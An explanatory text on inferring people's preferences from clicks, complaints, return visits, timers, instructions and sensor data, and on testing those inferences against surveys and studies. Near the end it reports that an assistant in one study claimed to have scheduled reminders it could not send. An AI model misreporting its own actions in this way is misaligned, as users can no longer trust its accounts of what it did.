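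The errors don't all go in one direction. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies find underestimates or accurate forecasts. In the MovieLens study, people's later ratings differed from their forecasts by an average of only 0.02 stars. Most of them had rated many films, so they had practice at knowing what they liked. Ana's forecast about a film probably deserves more trust than her forecast about working on a hospital ward, unless she has worked on one.

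### Embarrassing answers and missing answers

People may also hide preferences that embarrass them. If a researcher wants to know how many people enjoy celebrity gossip, she can ask each person to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals very little about any one person. If 70% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from people whose coin landed heads. The other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of people enjoy gossip.

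This method works only for groups. When asking Ana alone, it is better to promise privacy and avoid loaded words such as "waste". It also helps to ask about a specific choice, such as whether she wants the app to stop after ten minutes tonight, because that is harder to answer with a general remark about self-control.

People's answers vary even when they are honest. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, they gave exactly the same rating only 49% of the time, although the two ratings had a correlation of 0.86. So a half-star difference between someone's two ratings of a film is weak evidence that their taste has changed.

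People who don't answer are missing from the data, just like people who are never online. About 14% of the MovieLens members who saw the prompts gave at least one forecast. Reminders and payment can raise the response rate. Asking a small random sample persistently is often better than showing everyone a question that most will ignore.

### Questions for Ana

The table gives a question for each kind of preference missing from Ana's log. In the last column, we assume she answers in private and understands what will happen as a result.

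| Missing preference | Question | How far to trust the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Life away from the screen | "Which parts of an ordinary week would you least like to lose?" | A long way for choir, which she knows well, though she may forget to mention some things |
| The goal behind the nursing notes | "Would you keep reading if the course could no longer lead to a nursing job?" | Well for what she wants now, less for how much she would enjoy the job |
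| Her grandmother's tastes | To her grandmother: "What would you have picked yourself?" | Much further than anything in Ana's log |
| The river | "Would you vote for a clean-up that cost you $50?" | Well for whether she wants it, poorly for the exact amount |
| Whether the platform should exist | "Would you rather everyone you know left it for good, or everyone stayed?" | Moderately, since she has probably never experienced the first |
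| What other people see | "Which of these two posts should more people see?" | Well for those posts, less for posts in general |
| Films she never noticed | "How many stars would you give this one?" | Fairly well, especially if she has seen many similar films |
| Cookie banners | "If refusing took one click, would you refuse?" | Moderately, because saying yes costs her nothing |
| The 30 hours of videos | "Looking back at last night, when would you like to have stopped?" | Moderately, and further if she also accepts a timer |
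| Her new taste for gossip | "Are you glad you've come to like this?" | Well for her view now, but it can't speak for the Ana of last spring |

Few people will answer ten questions every week, so whoever holds the log has to choose which ones to ask. Chen and colleagues tried to predict which films were most worth asking about, and this helped modestly. Asking about the most promising quarter gave 36% of the total improvement in accuracy, compared with 25% for a random quarter.

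The order in which an assistant asks Ana questions should also depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do. If it plans her evenings, it should ask about Thursdays before it asks about cookies.

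## Adding assumptions and other kinds of behaviour

Some things Ana does without being asked are better evidence of what she wants than an ordinary click. She complains about posts, sets timers, corrects her assistant and goes back to some websites for years. But no record can determine a preference without a choice model, so an observer can use these actions as evidence only by assuming something about why she takes them.

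### A complaint button as a trusted signal

Twitter let people press "See less often" on a post they received as a notification. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used this button to interpret everything else people did with notifications. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each post and assumed that nobody presses the button on a post they value.

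Suppose that people press the button on 2% of the posts that have no value to them and on none of the others. Then

share of posts without value = share of posts that draw a press / 0.02

| What people did with the posts | Posts that drew a press | Without value, if the true rate is 2% | Without value, if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Retweeted | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

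The log doesn't contain the 2%, so the observer needs another fact to calculate it, such as the share of all posts that have no value. If people press the button on 0.6% of all posts and 30% of all posts have no value, the rate among posts with no value is 2%. If 60% have no value, it is 1%. Using 1% when the true rate is 2% doubles both estimates but leaves their order unchanged. The method could therefore still help Twitter choose between two posts, but not decide whether either is worth a notification.

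The order can also fail if annoyed people press the button more often after some actions than after others. Suppose some people retweet posts to mock them, and press the button on only 0.2% of the valueless posts they retweet. Then 0.1/0.2, or 50%, of retweeted posts have no value, which is twice the share for clicked posts.

The full method has three conditions:

- Whatever else people have done with a post, they press the button at different rates depending on whether they value it.
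- Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other recorded behaviour, which is reasonable if it is usually the last thing people do with a post.
- A press is equally good evidence that a post has no value whether or not the person clicked on it first.

Milli and colleagues also needed to know how often people click on posts they value and on posts they don't. They estimated this by comparing notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that none of the random notifications had value and that half of the chosen ones did. They call this method rough because an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value.

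They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. An early version represented only the steps the app required, such as opening a post before replying to it. The final version also allowed for people being more likely to press the button after clicking or opening a post.

| Behaviour | Chance that the post had value, early version | Chance that the post had value, final version |
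|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification in the app | 32% | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

Both versions started from a 50% chance, so the early one treated nearly everything people did as a sign that they disliked the post. People often have to open a post to find out whether they want to complain about it, so clicks and complaints occurred together. The early version left out the link between them, which made it wrongly treat clicking as a bad sign and was enough to reverse most of the results.

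The final version's figures look sensible, but the one for replies is doubtful because, as Epstein and colleagues suggested, people may often reply to posts they object to. Someone who has just written an angry reply may feel no need to press "See less often" as well. If so, the method would overestimate the value of posts that attract replies, for the same reason as with the mocking retweets.

The choice of button also matters. Milli and colleagues considered treating a like as a sure sign that the user values the post, but people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

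### Return visits

Another approach is to look at whether people come back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues. It assumes that moreish and valuable content both make a person more likely to return, but that the effect of moreish content fades quickly while the effect of valuable content lasts longer.

In their model, a visit that took place s days ago adds this much to a person's current rate of visits:

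a·f·exp(−f·s) + v·g·exp(−g·s)

Here a is the average number of further visits that a visit triggers through impulse, and v is the average number it triggers through value. The impulse effect fades at rate f, and the value effect fades at a slower rate, g. The table compares two visits with f at 4 and g at 1, the values that Agarwal and colleagues used in most of their simulations. The moreish visit has an a of 0.4 and a v of 0.1, while the valuable visit has an a of 0.1 and a v of 0.4.

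| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day after the moreish visit | Extra visits per day after the valuable visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Half a day | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each visit directly triggers half a further visit on average, so an observer who only counted returns couldn't tell them apart, but the timing of the returns differs.

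Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the timing of visits identifies both effects and which features of the content produce each. The proof requires the two effects to fade at different speeds and the content to vary enough to separate its features. They also assume that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before, which may well be false for recommenders that learn from every visit.

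Even when all the conditions hold, the proof shows only that there is a fast effect and a slow one. Calling the slow effect "value" is a further assumption, because a habit can also bring someone back for years. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. Ana may keep returning to a platform because her friends are there, even if she would welcome its closure. She may stop visiting her college's website because it helped her pass the exam, which is what she wanted from it.

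A drop in visits has other explanations too. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents a model in which people visit more often when they get more value, but lose interest after long use. In that model, someone who visits less after a week of heavy use may still like the content but need a rest from it.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works on real people. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on data they generated from their own model, so the data matched the method's assumptions. In that test, ranking items by inferred value achieved the highest value possible, while ranking by engagement achieved only about half as much once impulse and value conflicted even slightly. The method could not separate the effects of impulse and value when both faded at the same speed.

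It also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated person. At ten visits a day, Ana would need about 280 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest combining the records of similar people, which adds the assumption that those people want the same things.

### Limits people set on themselves

Ana may reveal more about her preferences by setting a timer than by anything she watches. The person who buys only small bags of Doritos similarly limits what she can choose later.

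Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies such limits with a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer. In the model, a person first chooses a menu of options, then later chooses from that menu, when temptation may affect her.

Suppose that on Sunday Ana thinks ahead and scores a documentary at 3 and gossip at 1, but expects to pick gossip if both are available. Her friend Ben scores gossip at 3 and the documentary at 1.

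| Menu for Monday evening | What Ana expects to watch | Her score on Sunday | What Ben expects to watch | His score on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary only | Documentary | 3 | Documentary | 1 |
| Gossip only | Gossip | 1 | Gossip | 3 |
| Both | Gossip | 1 | Gossip | 3 |

If both options are available on Monday, Ana and Ben click the same one. But Ana would block gossip on Sunday if she could, and Ben has no reason to. Someone who never felt tempted would gain nothing by removing an option, so blocking gossip is evidence of both what Ana prefers and what she expects to do if she doesn't block it.

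Milli shows that an observer who ignores temptation cannot recover the preferences people have before they are tempted. But if people foresee their temptations correctly, the observer can learn those preferences by asking them to compare menus. Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, and each additional item roughly doubles the total. The comparisons needed increase much more slowly, roughly in proportion to n² log n for n items, or n log n if an approximate answer is enough.

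The assumption that people foresee their temptations is a strong one. If Ana always believes she'll stop after ten minutes, she won't set a timer, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she is happy with her viewing. If she does set one, it may only be because her phone suggested it during an update or because she wants to save the battery.

Limits are more informative when people give something up for them. Paying for an app that locks her out until morning is much stronger evidence of what Ana wants than setting a timer she can dismiss with one tap. If she later removes the lock, she may have given in or changed her mind, like the woman who asked her assistant for fast food.

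### Changing the page at random

When a company controls the page, it can replace some assumptions about layout with measurements. In the logistic formula, Ana's 80 clicks in 100 could mean that she prefers the video, or that she prefers the article but the video has a larger picture. Suppose that the app now tosses a coin to decide which of the two gets the larger picture. If the picture's pull is equally strong on either item, it is b when the video has the picture and −b when the article does. The log-odds of opening the video are then:

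- with the larger picture on the video: β(Δu + b)
- with the larger picture on the article: β(Δu − b)

Half the sum of the two log-odds is βΔu, and half the difference is βb. If Ana opens the video 80% of the time whichever item has the larger picture, picture size doesn't affect her choice and she prefers the video. If she opens it 80% of the time when it has the larger picture but only 7% of the time when the article does, the log-odds are 1.39 and about −2.59. Half their sum is −0.6, so she prefers the article. With the coin flip, we can tell which item she prefers, but not whether her preference is strong or she just chooses consistently.

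The method can fail if pictures attract more attention to some items than to others. Enlarging a shocking photograph may increase attention far more than enlarging a photograph of a committee meeting.

Random display also lets a company learn how people respond to items that its recommender would never have shown them. An app that has classified Ana as a gossip reader, for example, might never offer her choral music. Random display does make recommendations worse, but limiting it to 1% of page views would keep that effect small, and 100,000 page views would still give 1,000 random ones.

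Sometimes no version of the page is neutral because one of two items has to be on top. An observer can then look for people who make the same choice whichever item is on top. Suppose that 75% of people open a video when it is on top, and 45% of a similar random group open it when an article is on top. If nobody picks an item because it is lower, we can divide people into three groups.

| What people open | Share of people |
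|---|---|
| The video, wherever it is | 45% |
| The article, wherever it is | 25% |
| Whichever is on top | 30% |

If people who choose consistently pick what they prefer, between 45% and 75% of everyone prefers the video. Among the consistent people alone, the figure is 45/70, or 64%. It would be 64% overall only if the people who follow the layout had the same tastes as the others. But those who follow the layout may hardly care, or may be newcomers who don't yet know what they like.

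People can regret choices they make consistently. Someone who can't resist gossip may open it whether it appears at the top of the page or at the bottom, so changing its position removes the influence of position but not of temptation.

The observer also has to decide which differences between pages are irrelevant. Most people would agree that an item's position shouldn't affect how much someone wants it. But if a reader opens a story only when the page doesn't carry the warning "this story is unconfirmed", her choices are consistent, because the warning gives her new information. Her choice with the warning is probably the better guide to what she wants.

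### Reading corrections, commands and clicks together

Ana also expresses preferences when she corrects her assistant, gives it an instruction or switches it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a common way to interpret all these actions. For each one, the observer works out what else the person could have done and which outcome each option stands for. The observer then assumes that people tend to choose options with better outcomes:

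P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / (sum of exp(β·r) over all the options)

P(c) is the chance that the person chooses option c, r(c) is the reward of the outcome that c stands for, and β is how consistently she chooses. With two options, this is the formula for Ana's clicks with the effect of the layout left out. The table applies it to Ana and her assistant.

| What Ana does | What else she could have done | What the observer infers |
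|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two plans for Saturday | Picked the other | She prefers the first plan |
| Moves her study session from 7 to 8 | Moved it elsewhere or left it | The plan is better with the session at 8 than at other times |
| Types "no gossip on weeknights" | Given a different instruction | Evenings that fit this instruction are better than those that fit others |
| Switches the assistant off while it is booking a trip | Let it finish | No trip is better than that trip |

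Considering what else a person could have asked for also prevents some overly literal interpretations. An assistant could obey "no gossip on weeknights" by showing Ana a blank screen, but she would have asked for a blank screen if she had wanted one. Similarly, Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a machine for doing better or worse than they expected. A thumbs-down for a good film may only mean that Ana expected a better one.

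Even the state of a room can be evidence of people's preferences. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a carpet that lies across a shortcut but has no footprints on it. A robot can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet without having seen them do so.

If each action is independent evidence of the same reward function, the observer can combine them by multiplying. Suppose that Ana prefers either documentaries or gossip by one point, and that the observer starts with even odds. In the formula, each choice then multiplies the odds by exp(β) in favour of whatever she chose. If β is 0.5 for a click and 4 for a typed instruction, the results are:

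- Ten clicks on gossip multiply the odds by exp(5), or about 148, in favour of gossip.
- One instruction to avoid gossip multiplies them by exp(4), or about 55, in favour of documentaries.
- Together they leave odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of gossip.

But if autoplay was on and the ten clicks followed from the first, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Counting them as one gives odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of documentaries. The answer depends on the two values of β and on whether the clicks were independent, and the observer has to learn or assume all of these.

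The kind of feedback a person chooses to give can also be informative. If Ana switches the assistant off when she could have corrected it, the mistake was probably serious. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations of good behaviour were the most useful feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

Some people choose actions to teach the machine, like those who train their feeds. Milli found that assuming people choose good outcomes gives more robust results than assuming they are teaching, even when they are teaching. So an observer who isn't sure whether a like was meant to teach should probably treat it as an ordinary choice.

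Combining evidence in this way assumes there is one reward function to find. If Ana clicks on gossip at midnight and forbids it in the morning, the calculation treats one of the two as noise. But she may have two conflicting preferences, or one that has changed. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

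### Getting people's answers to fit the model

The remedies so far look for a model that fits people's behaviour. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a machine learns a reward function from people's comparisons.

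The participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. A person can judge the clips in at least two ways. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal and each clip lasts three moves.

| Clip | Points during the clip | Moves left to the goal | Total if the vehicle then goes straight there |
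|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out of its way for two coins | −1 | 11 | 38 |
| Heads for the goal | −3 | 7 | 40 |

Someone who counts the points in each clip prefers the coins, while someone who judges how good the decisions were prefers the direct route. A machine designed for one way of judging will infer the wrong rewards from people who judge the other way.

The researchers taught everyone the points in advance, so they knew what the participants were trying to achieve. They then tried three ways of getting people to judge by points or by decisions:

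- Showing people the relevant number for each clip made their answers fit either model better. A company couldn't do this in practice, because it would already need to know the reward function.
- Training people to judge in one of the two ways also worked for both, with ten people in each group. When other participants trained on the vehicle game and then judged a different game, training in counting points still worked but training in judging decisions didn't. The researchers suspect that the participants were tired.
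- Changing only the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards counting points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well the answers fitted.

In a version of the game with random outcomes, one question moved people significantly towards a model it wasn't meant to promote. These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

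A better fit also doesn't guarantee a better result. People trained to count points did so more reliably, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem in the model that counts points.

This approach would be harder to use with Ana, because nobody can teach her what she wants and then check the answer. If her assistant trained her to compare evenings by hours of study, her answers might become very consistent but leave out everything else she cares about. The approach also cannot be applied to old logs, since people have already made those clicks.

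### Longer and offline records

A longer record, or one that covers activity away from the screen, can supply missing facts with fewer assumptions about Ana's mind. If the record includes her exam and first job, an observer can see what she does when reading notes no longer serves a further purpose. If it includes where she goes, the observer can see that she spends every Thursday evening at the church hall.

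The observer still has to assume that the sensor measures something the user cares about. Her phone's location would be the same whether she was at choir practice or at a support group in the next room, and whether she loved singing or was only there to drive her grandmother. Sensor data can add information about what she did, but the observer still needs a choice model to infer her preferences from it.

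She gives up a lot of privacy compared with what the observer learns. A phone that records its location every five minutes makes 8,064 entries in four weeks. Four two-hour choir practices account for 96 of them, or about 1%. The other 99% record where she sleeps, whom she visits and which clinic she uses. A microphone that could detect singing would also record the rest of the choir, who haven't agreed to be recorded.

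The phone could share less of Ana's data by doing the analysis itself and passing on only "busy on Thursday evenings". But asking Ana what she does on Thursdays would take her a few seconds and reveal more. Offline records are most useful for things people can't easily report, such as how well they slept. The records' owner should decide whether to share them.

### Facts to check and judgements to make

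An observer can test some of these assumptions. Others are judgements about what counts as a mistake or whose view should prevail, and more data can't settle them.

| Remedy | A fact someone can check | A judgement someone has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint button | Do annoyed people press it as often after retweeting as after clicking? | Can a post that annoys Ana still be valuable to her? |
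| Return visits | Do the effects of visits fade at two different speeds? | Is a lasting habit a sign of value? |
| Self-imposed limits | Does Ana predict her own lapses correctly? | Does the Ana who set the timer outrank the Ana who dismissed it? |
| Random display and consistent choices | Did chance really decide the layout? | Which differences between pages should be irrelevant to a choice? |
| Combining kinds of behaviour | How consistent are clicks and instructions when the goal is known? | Should midnight clicks and morning instructions count towards one set of preferences? |
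| Guiding people's answers | Do people follow the model they were taught? | Should an evening count as good for its outcome or for the decisions behind it? |
| Offline records | Does the sensor detect what it claims to? | Is the information worth the loss of privacy? |

Suppose two analysts agree on every fact about Ana's 30 hours of videos. They know she set a ten-minute timer each evening, usually dismissed it, enjoyed what she watched and slept badly afterwards. One may still call the extra viewing a lapse, while the other calls the timer overcautious. Whichever view goes into the model, the analyst should write it next to the inferred preference, where Ana can read it and object.

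## Testing whether an inferred preference is correct

Suppose an analyst has inferred from Ana's log that she would rather watch gossip than documentaries on weekday evenings. Analysts usually test a model by hiding part of the log, having the model predict it, and counting how often the model is right. If the model predicts 90% of the hidden clicks, the analyst knows a lot about how Ana clicks but may still be wrong about what she would rather watch.

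### Why predicting the next click is not enough

Clicks held out for testing come from the same situations as the rest of the log. Explanations that fit the log equally well, such as a taste for gossip and a layout that always puts gossip on top, therefore tend to predict the held-out clicks equally well.

Better controls don't solve this problem if the test still uses only behaviour. *Beyond the Click* (2026) describes a method that infers search users' states of mind from their logs. To pass its test, a model that uses the inferred states must outperform both a model without them and a model given the same states shuffled within each session. The shuffled comparison guards against an improvement that comes only from giving the model an extra input.

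But the models predict only things like whether the session will continue and whether the next action will explore something new. Suppose the method labels some users "frustrated" when they are really in a hurry. The label could still pass the test by correctly predicting that they will soon leave.

### A procedure for testing an inference

Someone who wants to know whether an inferred preference is correct can take these steps:

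1. **Compare it with evidence of another kind.** If Ana prefers gossip, she should also pick it when the documentary is equally prominent, or when she plans her evening in advance. The analyst must not have used this evidence to make the inference.
2. **Check that it beats the population average.** If 85% of people dislike being tracked, a program that says so about everyone will be right 85% of the time without looking at a single log.
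3. **Allow for the unreliability of the yardstick.** If Ana gives different answers to the same question in March and April, no inference can match both.
4. **Act on it in a small way that she can undo.** A change to one evening's recommendations is enough to start with.
5. **Ask her about the result.** She should answer soon afterwards and again later, in case she changes her mind.

An easy way to do the second step is to swap the inferences between people. Park did this with the stated interests of the news app's users. Of the 77% match with their clicks, only 15 percentage points came from pairing each user with their own interests.

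### What a month of websites and apps revealed

*Predicting demographics, moral foundations, and human values from digital behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2019) reports an early large test of this kind. The researchers recruited 7,633 Americans; 5,008 shared a month of web browsing on a computer, and 2,625 shared a month of phone use. The exercise study by Mejova and Kalimeri used the phone group. Everyone also filled in questionnaires about their morals and values, so the researchers could compare their behaviour with their answers.

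For each moral or value, the researchers split people into a high and a low half. They then trained a model to tell the halves apart and tested it on people who were not in the training data. They measured its success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random person from the high half above one from the low half. As in the exercise study, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

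For example, suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three people who care a lot about fairness, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two who don't. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second gives six pairs. The person who cares about fairness has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the model's AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC is useful because accuracy can look impressive when nearly everyone gives the same answer. About 92% of the participants didn't smoke, so a program that called everyone a non-smoker would be right about 92% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would give everyone the same score. The researchers' best model of smoking reached an AUROC of 0.64.

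| What the model predicted | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 |
| Age group | 0.71 |
| Purity (concern about physical and spiritual contamination) | 0.67 |
| Authority (respect for social order) | 0.66 |
| Care (concern about others' suffering) | 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.58 |
| Benevolence (concern for the people one is close to) | 0.56 |

The logs were therefore much more useful for predicting who people were than what they valued. For benevolence, the model ordered 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These figures slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because each is the best of four results from different sets of data. The other three results for benevolence were between 50% and 54%.

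The model used crude data on how often a person had visited each website or opened each app, with nothing about the content of the pages. It could not distinguish someone who read about a famine from someone who read the football results on the same news site. An app also counted as in use whenever it was open, even if the person was ignoring it.

The inputs that best predicted a moral value often had a purpose closely related to it. A Bible app was among the best predictors of purity, and the petition site change.org was among the best predictors of care. Being kind to friends is less clearly linked to visiting any particular website.

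### How unreliable questionnaires limit the score

Low scores could also mean that the questionnaires were unreliable. A questionnaire's reliability, R, is the share of the variation in its results that comes from real differences between people. The rest comes from chance, such as a misread question or a bad mood. Even if an observer knew everyone's true benevolence, her judgements would correlate with the questionnaire's results at only √R.

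Kalimeri and colleagues estimated reliability from how well people's answers to related questions agreed. The figure for benevolence was 0.81, which gives a highest possible correlation of √0.81, or 0.9. We can convert this to an AUROC if the true values and the scores follow the usual bell curve. For a correlation of r and a split into equal halves,

AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2)

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94, so chance errors in the questionnaire can't explain why the model reached only 0.56. Reversed, the formula converts an AUROC of 0.56 to a correlation of about 0.13, and the 0.67 for purity to about 0.37.

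Researchers often estimate what a correlation would be with a perfectly reliable measure by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. The result can depend heavily on how they measure reliability. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, a study of Facebook page likes, used a short personality test with only two questions per trait. The expected agreement between the two questions was as low as 0.38 for one trait, but the expected reliabilities when people retook the test were at least 0.79. A correlation of 0.30 would rise to 0.49 with the first figure and only to 0.34 with the second. According to the study, agreement between questions may be the wrong measure of reliability for such short scales.

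The adjustment also corrects only for chance errors. People with high standards may modestly underrate their own kindness every time they answer, which would make the questionnaire reliable but inaccurate.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) reported much better results for personality. The 86,220 volunteers had answered 100 questions about themselves. Predictions from their Facebook Likes correlated with these answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends. By the formula above, 0.56 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76.

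Beating friends is a harder test than beating the population average, since friends know things about a person that never appear on a screen. But the correlation still leaves a lot unexplained. *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that two measures with a correlation of 0.40 share only 16% of their variation (0.40 squared). With a correlation of 0.56, they share 31%.

The predictions from Likes were also more accurate than friends' judgements for outcomes such as substance use and physical health, and for some outcomes they were more accurate than people's own answers. This is another kind of useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the personality judgements were right. A Like for a brand of beer may help predict how much a person drinks even if the model's estimate of her personality is wrong.

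Likes may be more informative than visits because a person who presses "Like" deliberately chooses something she wants to be associated with. But Likes seem to predict values less well. Kalimeri and colleagues report that the same researchers also tried to predict values such as benevolence and tradition from Likes, and got low scores.

Inferring someone's personality correctly is also not enough to know what they prefer. If Ana's Likes show that she is outgoing, an assistant can't infer from that whether she would rather spend Thursday at choir or at a party.

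### Full shopping sessions and a modern language model

Both studies used simple records and simple models, so they don't show how well a modern system would do with more detailed records. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 full Amazon shopping sessions, including clicks, scrolling, searches and page contents. "Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others believe and want.

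For each action, the model first listed the options the shopper could have chosen. It then suggested beliefs that would explain the choice. Each belief had to refer to both the chosen option and a rejected one. The model wrote seven competing profiles of the person from up to 50 of these beliefs. The researchers combined the profiles' predictions, giving more weight to published averages when the evidence was weak.

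The profiles were first tested on shopping. Each profile was built from 70% of a person's sessions and used to predict which of 11 product categories would appear in the other 30%. For all 27 people in this test, at least one of the top three predictions was right.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because naming the most popular categories for everyone succeeded for 24 of the 27. The average person shopped in about four categories, and with four correct answers, three random guesses would include at least one about 79% of the time. The profiles did put the categories in a better order, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for popularity. They therefore contained some information about individual shoppers, though the test still checked them only against more shopping data.

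The researchers then compared the profiles with 46 people's own ratings of five personality traits, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Prediction | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The middle of the scale for everyone | 1.022 |
| Claude's direct estimate from one profile | 0.945 |
| Published averages for each trait | 0.836 |
| Seven profiles combined | 0.762 |
| The average of these 46 people for each trait | 0.662 |

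The combined profiles beat the published averages but not the group's own average. Nobody could have used the group's average in advance, because calculating it requires the answers, but it shows how small the error can be when everyone gets the same prediction. The combined method could therefore have beaten the published averages just by being closer to this group's average, without distinguishing between people.

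The correlation is a better test of whether the profiles captured how one shopper's personality differed from another's. It averaged 0.10 across the five traits, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.26. Since the range includes zero, the profiles may have contained no information about those differences.

Simpler methods that used one profile had average correlations of −0.10 and −0.01. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model systematically stereotypes people, for example by treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. But with only 46 people, these correlations may be no different from zero.

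The profiles seemed to do better at predicting attitudes to shopping, with a reported accuracy of 76.6%. This means that predictions missed by an average of 0.94 points on a five-point scale, where the largest possible error is four points, not that 76.6% of the answers were right. If people's answers were typically one point from the middle, predicting "3" every time would score 75%. The researchers compared the result with other ways of using the language model, but not with predicting the average answer, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from knowing the individual.

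### Why a truer profile can predict worse

The same researchers also tested whether the profiles helped the model predict a shopper's exact next action. They compared these profiles with ones written from interviews, personality tests and other information people had given about themselves.

| Information given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Next actions predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| No profile | 19.1% |
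| Profile from interviews and other answers | 17.1% |
| Profile inferred from behaviour | 25.7% |

Inferred profiles can predict clicks better than interviews do without describing people more accurately. In an interview, Ana might say that she sings in a choir and wants to be a nurse. A profile inferred from her shopping might record that she compares three prices and then goes back to her basket. The interview is more useful for almost any decision about her life, even though the profile better predicts her next click in a shop.

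Chen and colleagues write that both kinds of profile beat having none, but in this experiment the interview profiles were worse than no profile at all for predicting exact next actions. They caution that the inferred profiles' advantage doesn't mean they reflect a better understanding of people. The inferred profiles describe specific shopping episodes, which may simply suit the task. A fairer test would rewrite the interviews in the same style, or remove the episodes from the inferred profiles.

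### Asking people whether the inferences are right

Another option is to show people what a system has inferred about them and let them judge it. In the study by Shaikh and colleagues, participants judged just over three-quarters of the statements about them to be correct. But a statement can be correct without being informative. One statement was that a participant "values their privacy", which is true of a great many people. Another participant praised the system by recommending it as a replacement for zodiac signs, but horoscopes also seem accurate to many readers because they fit almost anyone.

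The researchers recognised that a system could score well on accuracy by making obvious statements, so they also asked people to compare statements from different versions of the system. The full version was about as accurate as two simpler ones (76% compared with 74% and 73%), but people preferred its statements more often. To measure how specific the statements are to an individual, a researcher could mix in some about another participant. If Ana accepts 76% of the statements about her and 60% of those about someone else, only the 16-point difference is evidence that the system has inferred something particular to her.

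Each statement also came with a confidence level, which matters because an assistant could act on the confident ones and ask about the rest. All the email statements with the highest confidence were correct. To test the levels as a whole, the researchers calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The system scored 0.17 with emails and 0.28 when it watched people's screens.

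Confidence levels can also be compared with the population average. If 76% of statements are correct and a system gives each one a confidence of 76%, it scores 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. The varying confidence levels in the email study were barely better than that. In the screen study, where 79% of statements were correct, a constant 79% would have scored about 0.17, considerably better than the actual 0.28. Nobody knew the 79% in advance, and the errors came mainly from too little confidence, which is safer than too much. But an assistant that relied on those levels would often ask unnecessarily.

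### Acting on an inference

When an assistant acts on an inferred preference, the person can judge the result instead of a description of herself. Shaikh and colleagues' system correctly inferred from one participant's screen that he enjoyed planning trips. It offered him a few ideas for his honeymoon, and he liked that it left the rest of the planning to him.

Across the five people in that study, 25% of suggestions earned one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. This doesn't directly measure how many inferences were right, because a suggestion can fail for other reasons. About 21% of suggestions were on the right track but went wrong when the system tried to carry them out. For example, the system may well have been right that one participant wanted to watch a basketball game, but it told him it had scheduled reminders when it had no way of sending them.

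A bad suggestion can also have a good result. The system summarised a podcast for another participant and linked it to her research. She called the links "total garbage", but the suggestion finally got her to listen to the podcast, and she then worked for hours. An observer who saw only that she was pleased might wrongly conclude that she had wanted the summary.

A blind comparison avoids some of these problems. Ana's assistant could write two plans for each of 20 evenings, one based on what it has inferred about her and the other on what people like her usually want. It would show her each pair in random order without telling her which is which. If neither kind of plan suited her better, there would be only about a 2% chance of her picking the personal one 15 or more times, so that result would be good evidence that the inferences help. Both plans should be equally detailed and easy to carry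 out, because otherwise she may choose one for those qualities.

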